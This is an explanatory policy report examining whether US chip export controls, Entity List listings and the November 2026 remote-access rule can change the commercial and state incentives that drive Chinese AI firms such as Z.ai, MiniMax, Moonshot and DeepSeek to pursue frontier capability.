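# Can export controls and other supply-side measures change why Chinese AI firms seek advanced capability?

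## What does the question ask?

Export controls are government rules on which goods and technology may leave a country and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit Chinese access to the chips that power artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make those chips. Other American measures and proposals target rented computing power and the outputs of American AI models. These are all supply-side measures, meaning that they make an input to AI scarcer, more expensive or riskier to obtain. Charles Sun (2026), a China-focused policy analyst, asked whether any such measure could change the rewards that make it rational for every Chinese AI firm to seek greater capability. He answered "On current evidence, it cannot" in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, which the legal and security site Lawfare published on 7 May 2026.

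The rewards Sun has in mind include state subsidies and access to the Chinese market, and he counts the penalties for firms that try to leave as part of the same system. He calls this system an "incentive architecture"; a plainer name is demand-side incentives. He was replying to two writers who wanted Washington to do more. Joe Khawam's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, in Just Security, proposed escalating sanctions against Chinese laboratories that copy American models. Ryan Fedasiuk's *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) described the rapid spread of free Chinese models abroad. Sun grants that the existing controls have raised Chinese costs, slowed some transfers of capability and preserved part of the American lead. But he argues that they leave the rewards in place, and may even strengthen them by making firms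 more dependent on the Chinese state. He says he would be wrong if Chinese chips were so far behind foreign ones that firms could no longer train competitive models on them.

### What a frontier model takes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term for models at or near the state of the art. A firm that keeps the same model will therefore fall behind the frontier as others improve theirs.

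Building such a model from scratch takes data, specialised researchers and engineers, and computing power ("compute"), which in practice means specialised chips and the software and infrastructure that run them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of acquiring these inputs for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. The policy debate focuses mostly on chips, partly because they are physical objects that a government can try to stop at a border. Researchers can move or stay for reasons that export rules don't affect, and much of the data is on the public internet.

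Training produces the model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. These strengths, called weights or parameters, hold what the model has learned. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, with less compute and much more human labour.

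Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is a separate expense from training it. This expense grows with the number of users and the difficulty of their requests. Inference costs have also grown because many recent models work through a problem in explicit steps before answering, which takes extra compute. A firm can therefore own enough chips to train a good model but too few to sell it widely. DeepSeek may have been in that position in early 2025, when it restricted access to its new R1 model. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) presumes that the company lacked the compute to serve everyone who wanted the model. In support, it cites Wang Qi, an executive at the cloud-computing provider Tencent Cloud, who had suggested that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by making inference scarcer or more expensive.

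Distillation is one of two techniques that let a firm skip much of the expense of training. Developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have substantially improved a model with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Laboratories routinely distil their own models without objection. The dispute with China concerns firms that distil a competitor's model against its owner's terms. Because the student needs an existing teacher, distillation can move a firm towards the frontier quickly but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

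The other technique is to start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) distinguishes releasing a model's weights from releasing its training data and other components, which developers often keep private. Once developers release the weights, they cannot recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. A firm that wants a strong model can therefore train one, distil one, license one or build on an open-weight one, and "capability acquisition" covers all four.

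### The firms

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts more broadly and finds dozens of companies producing competitive models. These developers differ considerably in who funds them and what they want a model for.

DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. Fortune (2026) reports that its managers have told investors they will put research before short-term sales. DeepSeek's backers include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national AI investment fund. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* also lists the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors in DeepSeek's latest round.

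Moonshot AI's release of its open-weight model Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 revived the American argument about Chinese AI within days. On 21 July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against laboratories that had built their models on "theft" (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*).

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, put Z.ai on the Entity List. The listing bars sellers from sending the company controlled American items without a licence. Seventeen months later, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), its GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. The release date alone cannot show what Z.ai would have built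 without the listing.

MiniMax works with text, images, video and sound. When it launched its H3 model in July 2026, the company claimed to offer high-resolution video at under a third of the usual price per second. Liu (2026) reported the claim in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

Alibaba and ByteDance are much larger businesses for which AI is one line among several. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen models, which had passed 700 million downloads by April 2026, by Fedasiuk's count. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the Seedance video generator. It also trains models that it never sells but uses to choose which video a viewer sees next. A better model can earn ByteDance money through advertising and viewing time even if no outside customer buys access to it.

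Huawei and SMIC supply chips. Huawei designs the Ascend line, China's leading alternative to chips from the American company Nvidia, and plans to sell the next generation, the Ascend 960, in 2027. Its chips still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). SMIC, a partly state-owned manufacturer, makes processors for Huawei. When Washington blocks a shipment of foreign chips, DeepSeek loses hardware it could have used, while Huawei faces less competition. It is therefore risky to assume that everyone in "China's AI industry" wants the same thing from the controls.

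### Three demands

A Chinese AI firm may want three different things that much of the debate treats as one. It may want capability, meaning a model that does more. It may want compute to train or run that model. And it may want foreign chips in particular, because they are faster or because its engineers already write software for them. A firm that wants one of these usually wants the others, but a policy can reduce one want while increasing another.

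A compute voucher, a Chinese local-government subsidy that repays part of a firm's computing bill, can raise demand for compute while lowering demand for foreign chips. In Beijing's Yizhuang development zone, according to Sun, the voucher repays 40 percent of the bill when the firm uses Chinese AI chips and 30 percent when it uses others. On a bill of 10 million yuan, a firm therefore pays 6 million if it uses Chinese chips and 7 million if it uses foreign ones. Either way, it gets compute below the market price, which encourages it to use more. But foreign chips are cheaper after the subsidy only if their bill before it is less than six-sevenths (about 86 percent) of the Chinese bill for the same job. The voucher makes capability cheaper to acquire without making it more valuable to the firm.

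A firm can also want a strong model, for whatever reason, without needing Nvidia's chips to build it. Gul reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and that within weeks of its release in June 2026 the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Distillation can reduce the compute a firm needs for a given level of capability, because a student model requires far less training than its teacher did. Newer models that reason in steps can have the opposite effect, raising a firm's need for compute after training has ended.

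A fall in Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips is, on its own, weak evidence that Chinese firms want capability less. They may have found substitutes, or they may want the chips as much as ever and be unable to get them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the second situation in a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers, when he said that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

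### Two readings

The question of whether a restriction can change why firms seek capability has an easy reading and a hard one, so people who appear to disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different questions.

On the easy reading, the question is whether a restriction can change what a firm chooses to do. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model of a certain strength is worth 500 million yuan to a firm, counting sales, subsidies and all other benefits. Training it would cost 200 million on foreign chips and 300 million on Chinese chips. The firm's payoff, which is what it gains minus what it spends, is therefore 300 million with foreign chips and 200 million with Chinese ones, so it buys foreign chips. If a ban removes that option, the firm switches to Chinese chips and is 100 million worse off, but it still builds the model, for the same reason as before. If the ban were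 so effective that the cheapest remaining route cost 600 million, the firm would give up, because the model would cost more than it is worth.

On the hard reading, the question is whether a restriction can change what capability is worth to a firm that has it, which was 500 million in the example. The restriction there did not change that value, even when the firm gave up, because any competitor that found a cheaper route would still collect the full 500 million. A measure that lowered that figure, say by closing a profitable foreign market to the finished model, would be a demand-side measure.

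For this reason, Khawam and Sun are partly discussing different things. Khawam also uses the phrase "incentive structure" in his Just Security article, but he means the balance of benefits and costs. He argues that Chinese laboratories expect a large gain from copying American models and almost no penalty, so sanctions that impose a penalty change the structure almost by definition. Sun uses the phrase only for the benefits, which a penalty on one route doesn't change, so both could be right. However, Sun's wording is slightly inconsistent, because he asks about the system that makes capability acquisition "the rational choice", and whether a choice is rational depends on its costs as well as its benefits. If every route became expensive enough, acquiring frontier capability would stop being rational even with the subsidies still in place. Sun in effect concedes this when he makes an exception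 for hopelessly inferior Chinese chips.

Supply and demand may also not be as separate as the example makes them. A model earns its 500 million only if the firm can run it for all the customers who want it. If the firm loses half the chips it needs for inference, the same model may earn much less. In that case, a supply-side measure has lowered the reward for capability, as Washington intended. Sun expects scarcity to have the opposite effect, by tying firms more closely to the state and so raising the reward for pleasing it. Both effects could operate at once in the same firm, and which is larger is an empirical question.

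The two readings may have different answers, and each needs to be tested with different evidence. The first can be tested just by observing which chips firms buy or rent, whether they train their own models or copy others, and whether any firm stops competing. The second requires evidence on what firms gain from a better model, such as revenue, investment and official favour, and on whether any change in those gains came from the controls or something else.

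## Why does it pay a Chinese AI firm to acquire capability?

A better model can bring a Chinese firm money from customers and investors, and the state adds its own rewards. The accounts that Chinese AI companies published in 2026 suggest that the market matters more than the state, at least for the firms nearest the frontier, although Sun writes almost entirely about the state.

### What customers pay

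Within a year, Z.ai went from mostly installing models on customers' own machines to mostly selling pay-per-use access to models on its own servers. Installations brought in 84.8 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2025, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), a Chinese business article on the company's results. A year later, 86.5 percent came through its API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to the models. The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half* reports total revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million) for the half-year, nearly five times as much as a year earlier.

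Z.ai also raised its prices. Li (2026) reported in the Wallstreetcn article *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* that the average API price had roughly doubled since the start of the year, while the volume of text the models processed had grown more than fortyfold. Customers were probably willing to pay more and use more because the models had become more useful to them, especially for writing software, which accounts for much of the growth. Z.ai's revenue in August alone was about 900 million yuan, nearly as much as in the whole first half. Its managers multiply that month's revenue by twelve to get "annualised" revenue of $1.6 billion, a projection that could prove too high or too low.

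MiniMax had revenue of $117 million in the first half of 2026, 60.8 percent of it from outside mainland China, according to Bu (2026) in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $79 million. Its founder, Yan Junjie, told investors that annualised revenue had passed $800 million in August, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). Business customers supplied about 80 percent of that revenue, up from 30 percent a year earlier.

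Moonshot's last reported revenue figure is smaller, but it predates the release of Kimi K3. Li (2026), in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (National Business Daily), reported annualised revenue above $300 million in mid-June, more than 70 percent of it from the API.

Foreign developers have moved to Chinese models quickly. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that on OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Developers go to OpenRouter to compare models and prices, so its traffic probably overstates the Chinese share of the wider market.

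Alibaba's AI business is far larger than any of these. Its AI cloud and compute revenue rose 53 percent from July to September, to nearly 61 billion yuan, according to Chan (2026) in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. That is more than sixty times what Z.ai earned in six months. Alibaba can give away its Qwen models and still profit from them if their users rent its servers.

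Competition at home makes the rewards less secure. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes a market of about 5,100 AI firms that undercut one another and poach one another's researchers. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 percent price cut for its V4-Pro model.

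A price war reduces what each model earns, but it hurts a firm with an average model most, because customers can get an equally good one for almost nothing. Z.ai was still able to double its average price in the same year that DeepSeek cut its own. Price competition therefore seems to lower the average reward for having a model but raise the reward for having the best one, which gives firms a reason to improve even without a government plan.

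### What investors pay

None of this has made the start-ups profitable. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue, and lost 2.07 billion. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and lost $358 million. Huxiu calculates that Z.ai's gross profit grew by about 160 million yuan over the year while its research spending grew by about 540 million. Judged by profit alone, acquiring capability has not yet paid off for either company.

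Investors have covered the gap. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share. The price reached HK$2,980 on 22 June and closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August, which valued the company at HK$556 billion. In July Z.ai sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion (roughly $4 billion), enough to pay for about six years of research at its early 2026 rate of spending.

Moonshot's fundraising shows how quickly a new model can change a firm's value. In June the company was seeking money at a valuation of $31.5 billion. It released Kimi K3 in July, and by the end of the month it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, against an original target of $1 billion to $2 billion. It was already sounding out investors for another round at $50 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is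 in Singapore dollars. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) reported the new round in early August. The $50 billion was an asking price, and the market as a whole may have risen too, but Moonshot was seeking a valuation $15 billion higher within weeks of releasing a stronger model.

Such rewards depend on what investors expect, which can change fast. Z.ai's shares lost about 60 percent of their value between the June peak and the end of August, while its sales were accelerating.

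### Registration

According to Sun, a firm must register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public, under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six ministries issued in 2023. The firm first assesses itself in a report of more than 100 pages, which covers where its training data came from, how the model performs on content-safety tests for 31 risks, and what the firm will do if the model produces forbidden output. It then files the report with the Cyberspace Administration. Once the service is registered, the firm must display the filing number on the product, as Graylin and Rosenwasser note. A firm that builds an application on a registered model completes a separate filing.

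Sun counts 748 registered services at the end of 2025 and another 435 applications in a separate category. A firm that skips the process risks fines, removal from app stores or suspension.

Access to the Chinese market is valuable, but the requirements that Sun lists cover what went into a model and what it outputs, not how capable it is. With 748 services already registered, registration alone gives a firm little advantage over its Chinese competitors. Its main commercial effect may be to protect Chinese firms from unregistered foreign services, which leaves them more of the home market to compete for.

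MiniMax earned most of its revenue in places where Chinese registration has no legal force, so Sun goes too far when he writes that registered firms "are the only firms that exist". He also writes that every firm in the compute voucher programmes has already registered. Beijing's city government asks applicants for proof of registration, but Yizhuang does not list it among its conditions.

### How a compute voucher works

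Yizhuang, which calls itself Beijing E-Town in English, sets aside 100 million yuan a year for compute vouchers. The zone explains the procedure in Beijing E-Town's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), its guide for the first half of 2026:

1. A firm operating in the zone rents AI chips from a provider with which it has no ownership ties, and uses them between January and June to train or run models.
2. It pays the whole bill itself.
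3. Between 31 August and 20 September it applies online, with the contract, tax invoices, bank receipts, two years of audited accounts and a usage statement that the provider has stamped.
4. Officials check the documents, experts review the claim and an outside auditor examines the finances.
5. The zone publishes the names of the successful firms and then pays them.

The voucher is therefore a partial refund, and a firm that rented chips in January waits until autumn for it. The refund covers chip rental but not storage, networking or security.

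Yizhuang's own guide sets one repayment rate of up to 30 percent of a firm's bill, whichever chips the firm uses, while Sun gives 40 percent for Chinese chips and 30 percent for others. On a bill of 40 million yuan, a firm using Chinese chips would get back 16 million at Sun's rate but at most 12 million under the guide. The guide for the previous half-year, Beijing E-Town's *经开区2025年下半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), has the same terms. The 30 percent rate appears again in Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town unveils city's first token economy policy package* (2026), an announcement of new subsidies from August. Sun may have taken the 40 percent from another document, but these official terms do not support it.

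His figures for Hangzhou are right. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024) offers subsidies of up to 30 percent on Chinese computing facilities and up to 20 percent on others. Beijing's city government runs a separate scheme, set out in Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券政策申报说明*. It pays different rates for different kinds of project and excludes equipment that national authorities have called unsafe or advised against. The rules don't name specific chips, but a firm that rented foreign chips the government disapproved of might get no subsidy.

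| Programme | Share of the bill repaid | Limit for one firm | Preference for Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yizhuang | Up to 30% | 20 million yuan a year | None in the official guides |
| Hangzhou | Up to 30% on Chinese facilities, 20% on others | 8 million yuan a year, with exceptions for some model developers | Ten percentage points |
| Beijing city | Up to 10%, 20% or 50%, depending on the project | 300,000 to 30 million yuan | No support for equipment that national authorities advise against |

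For a firm that trains large models, the limits matter more than the rates. A Yizhuang firm reaches the 20 million yuan limit once its computing bill is about 67 million. If its bill were 500 million, it would still get only 20 million, or 4 percent, and it would pay full price for any further computing.

The limits also shrink the reward for choosing Chinese chips. A Hangzhou firm gains the most, about 2.7 million yuan, when its bill is about 27 million. Once the bill passes 40 million, the firm gets 8 million whichever chips it chooses, unless the city grants it an exception. Even if Yizhuang did pay Sun's 40 percent, its limit would cap the difference at 5 million yuan.

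### Do the vouchers matter?

Alibaba's capital spending in July to September 2026 was 50.5 billion yuan. Yizhuang's annual voucher budget is about 0.2 percent of that, and the most it could pay any one firm is about 0.04 percent. Other cities spend more, but still little compared with Alibaba. Hangzhou budgets 250 million yuan a year, and Shenzhen's first batch of vouchers, in March 2025, came to nearly 200 million yuan for about 40 firms.

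Yizhuang's payments look small even compared with its announced budgets. By December 2025, the zone had paid out just over 126 million yuan under all its AI policies, according to China Daily's *Beijing E-Town's 'AI 20 Policies' ignite industrial innovation* (2025). That is little more than one year's budget for compute vouchers alone.

Savings on chips may matter more to a small company. China Daily gives the example of Beijing Xinyun Xinwang Data Technology, which saved about 21 percent on its chip costs. For a start-up with a few million yuan in the bank, a saving like that might determine whether it trains its own model or builds on somebody else's. But a start-up of that size will not produce a frontier model in either case.

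Sun anticipates this objection and argues that the structure of the subsidies matters more than their size, because they pay firms to build on Chinese computing. Engineers then adapt their software to the subsidised chips, which makes switching expensive even if no contract forbids it. A small early subsidy could therefore have a large effect later. This argument is reasonable for start-ups in Hangzhou but weaker for a frontier developer, whose computing bill is so far above the subsidy limit that it gets the same refund whichever chips it uses.

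Sun could find better support in the subsidies local governments pay to data centre owners. Some have cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. This discount is worth more to larger data centres, so it can influence a company like Alibaba in a way that a 20 million yuan voucher cannot. Beijing E-Town has also repaid cloud companies up to 10 percent of the price of servers with Chinese AI chips, capped at 10 million yuan a year. In that zone, the preference for Chinese hardware therefore reaches model developers through the cloud companies that rent them computing power.

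### The state as customer and investor

Compute vouchers make a model cheaper to build, and the state can also make a finished model worth more by finding customers for it. That is one purpose of "AI Plus", the national policy of using AI across the economy. CSET's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)*, a translation of the capital's version, lists target sectors that include robotics, education, healthcare, the power grid, surveillance, censorship and Party propaganda. The Star's *Beijing pours tens of millions of dollars into fostering Nvidia-free AI ecosystem* (2025) reports that Yizhuang planned a local AI industry worth 80 billion yuan that would rely entirely on Chinese chips and software.

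Yizhuang also subsidises the buyers of AI. Under Beijing E-Town's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, "model vouchers" repay an organisation up to half of what it spends on using a model, to a limit of 5 million yuan. The model must be registered, so here registration does bring a developer subsidised customers. In July 2026 Beijing E-Town (2026) opened an online platform where local firms can buy model services with an immediate subsidy of up to 65 percent.

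Model vouchers fit Sun's idea of a demand-side incentive better than the compute vouchers he writes about, because they increase sales of finished models. Hangzhou comes closer to paying for capability itself by offering up to ten developers between 200,000 and 1 million yuan each for models that lead in downloads and performance rankings and for open-source contributions. These amounts are tiny compared with Z.ai's research spending, which was about 1 million yuan every two hours in early 2026.

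Public contracts could be worth much more. Sun writes that the revenue of most Chinese AI companies "depends on government procurement and state-enterprise clients", but he gives no figures. MiniMax is an exception because most of its sales are abroad. Z.ai may once have fitted the description better, since it installs models on customers' own machines, which suits government offices that want to keep their data in-house. Its income from that work fell by about a fifth in the year its total revenue grew fivefold.

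State investment is large enough to matter to a frontier developer. In June 2026 Lin reported that DeepSeek was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by the state-backed National AI Fund. The round, which included other investors, was nearly as large as Alibaba's capital spending in a quarter. DeepSeek had initially refused outside capital. Lin thinks it came to prefer state-backed investors because it was short of compute, which they could provide along with money, more than because it wanted to please the government.

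Provincial governments also supply capital. Lin counts more than thirty that back AI companies of their own choosing, often in competition with one another and sometimes against Beijing's priorities. Anhui cites regional competition as the reason for its AI investments.

### The cost of leaving

Sun cites Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that sold AI subscriptions worldwide, as evidence that firms cannot easily leave this system. Manus built its product on American models such as Anthropic's Claude and took money from American investors. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. That December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion and committed to ending the Chinese operations. Chinese authorities barred the founders from leaving the country and opened a review. On 27 April 2026 they ordered the parties to withdraw the deal, citing only "laws and regulations".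 Lin describes this as Beijing's first use of its foreign investment security review to undo a completed acquisition.

The case is strong evidence that a Chinese founder can't count on selling to an American company, even after moving abroad, but weaker evidence that the state makes capability more rewarding. The founder of a valuable AI company can normally make money by listing its shares or selling it. When Beijing blocks a sale, it removes one of those options and makes the company worth less to its founders and investors. The threat of a blocked sale encourages them to keep the company Chinese, but gives them no additional reason to improve its models.

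Beijing also seems to object much more to foreign ownership than to foreign revenue. MiniMax earns most of its money abroad, and Moonshot's overseas business was growing fast when it began preparing a Hong Kong listing, yet neither has been treated as Manus was. "Exit" in Sun's sense means taking the company itself out of Chinese ownership, which few firms need to do to profit from a better model.

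### How much would remain without the state?

Nobody can reliably say what percentage of the incentive is commercial, because the state shapes the market in which Chinese firms earn their revenue. Registration shelters them from foreign competitors, AI Plus creates some of their customers, and provincial money keeps some of their domestic competitors in business. Lin estimates that market forces drive China's progress in AI as much as state direction does.

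For firms near the frontier, the market probably provides a larger share of the incentive than that. As a rough test, MiniMax's revenue from outside mainland China was $70.8 million in the first half of 2026, more than twice its worldwide revenue in the same months of 2025. Z.ai's July share sale raised over a thousand times the maximum that Yizhuang would give any firm in compute vouchers in a year. Without the vouchers, both companies would have nearly the same reasons to build a better model. DeepSeek's case is less clear, since state-backed money may bring it computing power that it could not easily get elsewhere. A small start-up in Hangzhou might stop training models altogether if it lost its vouchers.

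Sun's conclusion is therefore stronger than his explanation of it. If customers and investors supply most of the reward, chip controls do not remove it, just as they do not remove a subsidy. Sun treats the incentive as something inside China that American law cannot reach, but much of MiniMax's revenue comes from customers who live under other governments.

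## What do the supply-side instruments act on?

Most American restrictions on Chinese AI firms are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It lets the Commerce Department regulate exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The United States also claims jurisdiction over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so an American rule can stop a Taiwanese factory from shipping a chip to Shanghai.

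Most of the rules require a licence instead of banning a sale outright, so BIS can reject every application, approve some, or change its policy later without revising the list of controlled goods. It can also act quickly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department relied on ECRA to skip the usual advance notice and public comment when it tightened the rules in November 2026.

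### Chips and memory

The controls on AI chips date from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. At first the chip controls applied only to chips that could both calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections. A year later, BIS dropped the test of connection speed in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, and the controls then covered both chips.

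A firm that can't get a licence pays more for the same computing power. It can buy weaker foreign chips that fall below the limits, but it needs more of them and more electricity to run them. It can also buy Chinese chips and rewrite its software, or pay a smuggler's markup. The controls don't affect chips the firm already owns, or any method its engineers find for training a model with less compute. The controls are also sometimes loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200.

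High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside an AI processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it working. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) placed this memory under export controls. Nvidia's processors come with the memory attached, but Huawei has to find memory for its Ascend processors. The memory control therefore makes Chinese AI chips harder to produce, while the ban on Nvidia's chips makes Chinese ones easier to sell. Both make computing more expensive for DeepSeek. Neither applies to memory that Chinese companies manufacture themselves or bought before the rule.

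### The machines that make chips

Controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. The most important machines are for lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. China cannot buy the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, but it owns several hundred older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. Printing very fine circuits on an older machine takes repeated passes, which slows production and spoils more chips.

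*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese firms are beginning to make near-frontier chips this way. It judges that the older machines can "almost certainly" print millions of high-end dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) in 2026, for Huawei to package into AI chips. Huawei may end up with far fewer working AI chips if many dies are faulty or it runs short of memory. AEI wants Washington and its allies to stop China from buying and upgrading the older machines, because current controls still allow much of that trade.

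Equipment and memory controls bear most directly on the exception Sun makes for hopelessly inferior Chinese chips. Holding back the factories that make Huawei's chips could widen their gap with Nvidia's, whereas blocking Nvidia's sales cannot make Huawei's chips any worse. However, much of the critical equipment comes from Dutch and Japanese companies, so the result depends partly on governments outside the United States.

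### The Entity List

Most chip controls depend on what the item is and where it is going, but the Entity List restricts exports to named organisations. The Export Control Reform Act allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to list foreign organisations that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. A listed firm can lose access to ordinary American hardware and software as well as to advanced chips.

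The listing does not forbid Americans to buy from Z.ai or own its shares. The firm sold shares in Hong Kong and grew its revenue rapidly after BIS listed it. The listing may have made its models more expensive to build, but it did not stop customers from paying for them or investors from buying shares.

A listed company's subsidiary can also buy in its own name, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has listed it too or it passes the goods to its parent. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that automatically applied the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended the rule that November for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

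### Rented computing: the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese firm could often rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import. BIS advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that wanted to own the chips in a foreign data centre already needed a licence, because the rules applied to companies with Chinese parents even outside China. It could avoid that requirement by renting the chips from another owner.

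The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. It took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The phrase "super intelligence" comes from an executive order that substituted it for "artificial intelligence" in official language.

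Anyone who ships advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing to firms headquartered in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers firms whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. It applies whichever foreign country the data centre is in, even if the Chinese customer gets the computing through a reseller. BIS will judge applications case by case, so it can still approve some.

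"Significant" has a numerical definition. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

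1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The licence requirement begins at the equivalent of about 760 H200s. That is far too few to pre-train a leading model, but enough to refine an existing one or serve a moderate number of customers.

BIS adds up the computing power at one data centre or across several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and work as a unit. Chinese firms might stay below the threshold by renting a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for a large training run, because the chips must exchange data constantly. It could work for inference, because each site can answer different users' requests.

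The licence applies to the chips, not the rental contract. ECRA regulates the movement of goods, and renting computing power doesn't move a chip, so BIS also covers changes of use. If a data centre begins serving Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips arrive, its owner or operator must obtain a licence even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", so a court may eventually have to decide how far this reasoning extends. The rule also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States, because delivering a chip to a US site is not an export.

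Data centres that were already supplying Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but a weaker one to an operator content to keep renting out the chips it has.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it does not think they pose the same security threat. ByteDance may therefore be able to keep renting foreign chips to recommend videos, but its suppliers may need a licence to provide the same chips for Seedance, its video generator. Both uses can run on identical chips, so a data centre must know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is.

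The rule separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to China in these countries. Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the shipper reports them. A Malaysian cloud company thus needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia could receive without one. The exemption covers only this country requirement, so it doesn't appear to permit large-scale rentals to Chinese firms. Commerce can add more countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions.

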